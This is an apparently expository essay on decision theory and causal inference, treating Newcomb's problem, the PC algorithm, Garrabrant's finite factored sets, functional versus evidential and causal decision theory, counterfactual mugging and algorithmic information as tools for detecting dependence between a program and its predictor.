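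## A program and its predictor: two outputs of one computation

An investigator who sees only an agent's choices can't tell what computation produced them. Other observers may have the agent's program and can run it to predict what the agent will do. The program then affects both the agent's behaviour and the observer's prediction, although neither causes the other.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assumes that the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

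Suppose the agent is a program and the predictor runs a copy of it. Let f be the program's output, A the agent's action, P the prediction and B the contents of the opaque box. Each is a bit, where 1 means "one box" for f, A and P, and "full" for B. The causal graph has the arrows f → A, f → P and P → B. Many different programs each play once, 30% of them take one box, and someone logs all four bits for each game.

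### Four copies of one bit

If the predictor never errs, the log has four identical columns. All pairs are dependent, so the PC algorithm deletes nothing in its first round. In the second round, it conditions on one variable at a time, which makes the other three constant, so every pair it tests looks independent.

The result depends on the version of the algorithm. In the original version, as Colombo and Maathuis set it out, each deletion immediately changes which neighbours are available for conditioning. The algorithm can delete an edge only while one of its ends has another neighbour, so the last edge always survives. Standard implementations go through the variables in a fixed order, and the surviving edge joins the last two:

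| Order of the variables | Surviving edge | In the true graph? |
|---|---|---|
| f, A, P, B | P − B | yes |
| P, B, f, A | f − A | yes |
| f, P, A, B | A − B | no |

With exact probabilities, the order shouldn't matter even in the original version, but the theorem that guarantees this assumes faithfulness.

Colombo and Maathuis's order-independent version records every variable's neighbours at the start of a round and uses that list until the round ends. Every pair therefore has another variable to condition on, so the algorithm deletes all six edges. It returns four unconnected variables, although their columns are identical.

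A factored set needs only one factor for the four bits, so all four have the same history and none is strictly before another. Garrabrant treats them as one variable. In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he describes Newcomb's problem in the same way. What the agent does is a single variable, at one point in "logical time", and it is an input to both the filling of the box and the choice. He thinks the problem seems circular only because logical time and physical time appear to run in different directions.

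### A predictor that sometimes errs

Now suppose the predictor gets the program's output wrong 1% of the time, at random. Let e be 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise, so that P = f XOR e. The factors are f and e. The histories of f and A are {f}, and those of P and B are {f, e}. A is therefore strictly before P, although the predictor predicts before the agent acts.

The log supports this order. A XOR P is 1 exactly when the predictor errs. These errors are independent of A but not of P, since 2.3% of the "one box" predictions are wrong, compared with 0.4% of the others. The same test put the forecast before the umbrella, and here it needs about 1,600 rows.

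The result is partly right, because the prediction depends on the program's output and the predictor's errors, while the action depends only on the output. But the order of A and P changes if the errors occur elsewhere. Suppose the agent moves the boxes with a robot hand that sometimes slips and does the opposite of what the program chose, and let s be 1 when it slips.

| Where errors occur | History of A | History of P | Order |
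|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | {f} | {f} | the same |
| predictor | {f} | {f, e} | A strictly before P |
| hand | {f, s} | {f} | P strictly before A |
| both | {f, s} | {f, e} | neither before the other |

The causal arrows are the same in all four rows. If someone grabs the agent's hand, the action changes but the earlier prediction doesn't, so the action never causes the prediction. "A is strictly before P" describes how the information in A and P is related, and doesn't mean that A causes P.

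If someone could grab the hand, though, Garrabrant would include that possibility in the model. The hand then needs its own factor, as in the last row, and A is no longer before P. The last row also gives the right order for the computation, since f is strictly before both A and P. If the log includes f, the two-bit test can find this order from the data, whereas PC returns A − f − P without arrows. If the log contains only A and P, A XOR P depends on both, so the test is inconclusive.

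### The computation as a separate node

Decision theorists disagree about what the agent should do. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, while causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which the agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results.

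The three theories use the graph differently. If the agent initially thinks there is a 30% chance that it will take one box, and the predictor has a 1% error rate, the agent should assign a probability of 0.304 to the opaque box being full.

| Theory | Operation | Expected value of one box | Expected value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | condition on A | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | set A by intervention | $304,000 | $305,000 |
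| Functional | set f by intervention | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Setting the action A removes the arrow from the computation f to A, so the contents of the box don't change and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Setting f instead changes both the action and the prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It exists when two physical systems compute the same function. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no common history. If the calculators are also the same colour, that is a coincidence, because replacing one with a calculator of a different colour wouldn't change the colour of the other.

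The evidential and functional theories agree in Newcomb's problem but disagree about the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people like smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Without the lesion, the risk is 1%. An evidential agent avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke, because neither their action nor their decision procedure affects the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two problems differ because the predictor in Newcomb's problem contains an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure and the lesion doesn't. A log of actions and outcomes wouldn't be enough to tell the cases apart, since a common cause can produce the same correlations in both.

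A functional agent therefore needs a graph that already shows what depends on its computation. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to find such a graph from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) had earlier described it as plausible that graphs could represent such problems, but not obvious how they would do so. If the predictor runs the agent's code, an engineer can draw the arrow from f to P after reading both programs. It is harder to say whether the arrow belongs there if the predictor relies on written notes or a rough psychological model.

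A fixed program can give only one output for a given input, so asking what would happen if it gave a different one is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lack of a good account of such questions the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They regard the problem as technical and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. This shows that people can reason while uncertain about f, but not which other facts they should hold fixed when they imagine a different f.

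### Choosing an action or a rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that part of this difficulty can be avoided. It uses the graphs from the mouse experiment, which give each variable a mechanism. In the graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule has arrows to the agent's decision and to the mechanism behind the prediction.

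They classify decision theories by two properties. The first is whether the agent conditions on its choice, intervenes in an ordinary causal model, or intervenes in a "logical-causal" model. The second is whether the agent chooses an action given what it has observed or, in the theories they call updateless, chooses a whole decision rule without conditioning on its observations.

The second property matters in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. The agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor has put the million in one box if it expected the agent to take only that box upon seeing it full. Evidential and causal agents take both boxes when they see the million, because it is already there and the other box adds $1,000. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, so these agents receive $11,000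 on average. An agent that leaves the $1,000 behind whenever it sees the million, and otherwise takes both boxes, receives $990,010 on average.

The type of causal model matters when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In an ordinary causal model, the twins' decision rules are linked only by a common cause, because changing the compiled program inside one agent leaves its twin unchanged. In the logical-causal model, the agent imagines the source code compiling differently everywhere, which changes both twins.

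| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Functional, with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

The updateless causal agent takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem without any logical variables. An experimenter could also find the graph the agent needs. Assigning actions at random, in a way the predictor can't foresee, would show that the action doesn't affect the contents of the box. Assigning decision rules at random before the predictor examines the agents would show that the decision rule does affect the contents.

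The objection about unknown graphs therefore applies mainly to cases like the twins, where no experiment on one agent changes the other. MacDermott and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they couldn't yet say, even in principle, how functional agents could learn what they need to know, and that explaining it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality. They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as an adequate substitute because it needs only observational data. The updateless theory seems to differ from functional decision theory only in problems that some philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

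### Seeing the box without observing it

Letting the agent see the result of a prediction can make a problem contradictory. Suppose the predictor tries to predict the agent's actual choice, and the agent takes one box exactly when the million is missing. Any prediction is then wrong. In a graph, the action and the prediction would each depend on the other. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this loop by letting predictions depend on the decision rule, for example on what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

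Garrabrant approaches such loops by distinguishing between levels of detail. An agent can't contain a complete prediction of its own computation, and it could act contrary to such a prediction. It can see at most a less detailed version of that computation. In a factored set, a less detailed version of a variable is never strictly after the full one. Garrabrant suggests treating an agent's expectations about the effects of its choice as a less detailed version of those effects. The expectations can then come before the choice, and the choice before the effects, without creating a loop.

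His 2021 paper also defines what it means for an agent to observe an event. Let C be the agent's choice, E an event, and W everything the agent cares about. The agent observes E if both of these conditions hold:

- C is structurally independent of whether E happens;
- if E doesn't happen, C is structurally independent of W.

These conditions make it safe for the agent to choose as if E were certain. If E has probability q, the expected utility of a choice c is

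q · E[U | c, E happens] + (1 − q) · E[U | E doesn't happen].

The choice affects neither q nor the last term, so the option that is best if E happens is also best overall. An agent therefore loses nothing by updating on what it sees.

For the umbrella program, let C be what it does when the forecast is for rain. C has no effect on the forecast, and it makes no difference on days when the forecast is dry. The program therefore observes a forecast of rain. (To observe the forecast as a variable, an agent must divide into parts, one for each possible value, whose choices matter only when that value occurs.)

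In the transparent Newcomb problem, let C be what the program does when it sees a full box. Whether the box is full depends on C and on the predictor's errors, so the first condition fails. The agent therefore doesn't observe the million in Garrabrant's sense, even though it can see the money.

In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts the agent would have paid on tails. Let C be whether the agent pays on tails. C doesn't affect the coin, but it determines the payment on heads, so the second condition fails. An agent that has just seen tails can only lose by paying, yet with a perfect predictor, agents that pay gain $4,950 on average.

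Garrabrant also asks when it makes sense to suppose that a variable had a different value. He calls a variable counterfactable if its value reveals the value of every factor in its history. Changing the variable then means changing exactly those factors. A weaker version, relative to W, requires only that the factors in the variable's history carry no further information about W once the variable is known.

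| | Rain forecast | Full transparent box | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice doesn't affect the event | yes | no | yes |
| Choice doesn't matter otherwise | yes | yes | no |
| Agent observes the event | yes | no | no |
| Counterfactable | yes | no | yes |

The coin is itself a factor, so "if it had landed heads" has a clear meaning. "If the box had been full" is ambiguous, because the box could be full for two reasons. Either the program takes one box when it sees the million, and the agent gets $1,000,000, or the program takes both and the predictor expected otherwise, and the agent gets $1,001,000. Because the payout differs between these cases, the contents are not counterfactable even relative to the payout.

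The same definition helps explain the disagreement about the original problem. If the robot hand can slip, the action has the history {f, s}, and "if the agent had taken one box" could refer to a change in either factor. A different output (f) would probably have meant a different prediction, but a slip of the hand (s) would have left the prediction unchanged. People who recommend one box imagine changing f, and those who recommend both imagine something closer to changing s. As with total cholesterol, the effect of changing the action depends on how it is changed.

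### Probabilities for mathematical facts

So far, f has varied because there were many programs. For one fixed program and input, f is a mathematical fact, so a probability for f can describe only the uncertainty of someone who hasn't run the program. In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant recalls that they soon considered using these probabilities to infer "logical causality", an order of dependence among mathematical facts.

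They thought of using Pearl's methods, but Garrabrant now believes these methods would have failed because so many of the variables were exact functions of one another. He considers factored sets much closer to what is needed, but still far from ready. One major obstacle is the uniform distribution on four outcomes, which can arise when someone who can't compute two distant binary digits of π reasonably gives each a probability of one half and treats them as independent. As with two fair coins, no factored space can then represent all the independences among the digits and their exclusive-or.

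In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant suggests adding symmetries to a factored set. For a string of five bits, for example, one could require that swapping any two positions leaves the probabilities unchanged. All the bits would then have the same distribution, so equal probabilities would no longer count as coincidences. He doesn't know how inference would work in such a system, and doesn't expect the main theorem about independence to carry over directly.

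### Description length and a single program

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, propose a way to reason about single objects without probabilities. They write each object as a string of bits x and let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints it. The information that two strings share is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

up to a constant that doesn't depend on the strings. This is the number of bits one saves by describing them together. The algorithmic Markov condition is that, given the shortest description of its direct causes, a string shares no information with its non-descendants. Janzing and Schölkopf derive the condition from a model in which a short program computes each string from its direct causes and an independent input.

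It follows that if two strings share much information, one influenced the other or they have a common cause. Suppose two machines each print the same long, complicated string once. Ordinary statistical methods can't establish a dependence from one observation of each machine. Janzing and Schölkopf would look for a connection, such as an engineer who designed both machines.

The match must be complicated to count as evidence. If two people each write down the same 1,000 bits, that suggests they communicated, unless the bits are the beginning of π. A short program can print those bits, so the two strings share little information. Whether a match is surprising also depends on background knowledge. The genomes of two unrelated people are very similar because both are human, so a test for a closer relationship must treat the typical human genome as already known.

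This theory is of little use for one program that chooses once, because a single bit is smaller than the constants in its equations. It is more useful for a long record of choices. Suppose the program faces 10,000 different decision problems, and let a be the string of its choices and p the string of predictions. If the problems are treated as background knowledge and the program is 2,000 bits long, a contains at most about 2,000 bits of information, however irregular it looks. If 1% of the predictions are wrong, at random places, listing the errors takes about another 800 bits.

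Suppose a really needs 2,000 bits, and no other program of that length produces a string as close to p. We can then recover a from p by searching for the 2,000-bit program whose output is closest to p, but we can't recover p from a without the list of errors. The information in the choices is therefore part of the information in the predictions. This corresponds to A being strictly before P in the factored set, but again it doesn't mean that the choices caused the predictions. If there are no errors, the strings are identical and contain the same information.

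When four strings are identical, any one of them contains all the information in the others, so every pair is independent given a third. The order-independent PC algorithm would again delete every edge if it used this kind of independence. Comparing the strings directly would still show that they share something that needs an explanation.

K is also uncomputable, so any practical method has to replace it with something weaker, such as a file compressor, and may then miss real connections. For example, a predictor that stored the agent's program with strong encryption would appear unrelated to the agent until someone found the key.

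Even an ideal measure would miss some of the dependences that functional decision theory requires. It can detect that a predictor has copied a long and unusual program. But if the agent and the predictor independently arrive at the same short rule, their agreement gives no reason to suspect a causal connection, just as it wouldn't if two people both wrote down π. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent would still treat the prediction as depending on its own output, just as it would treat two distant calculators' answers to the same sum as dependent.
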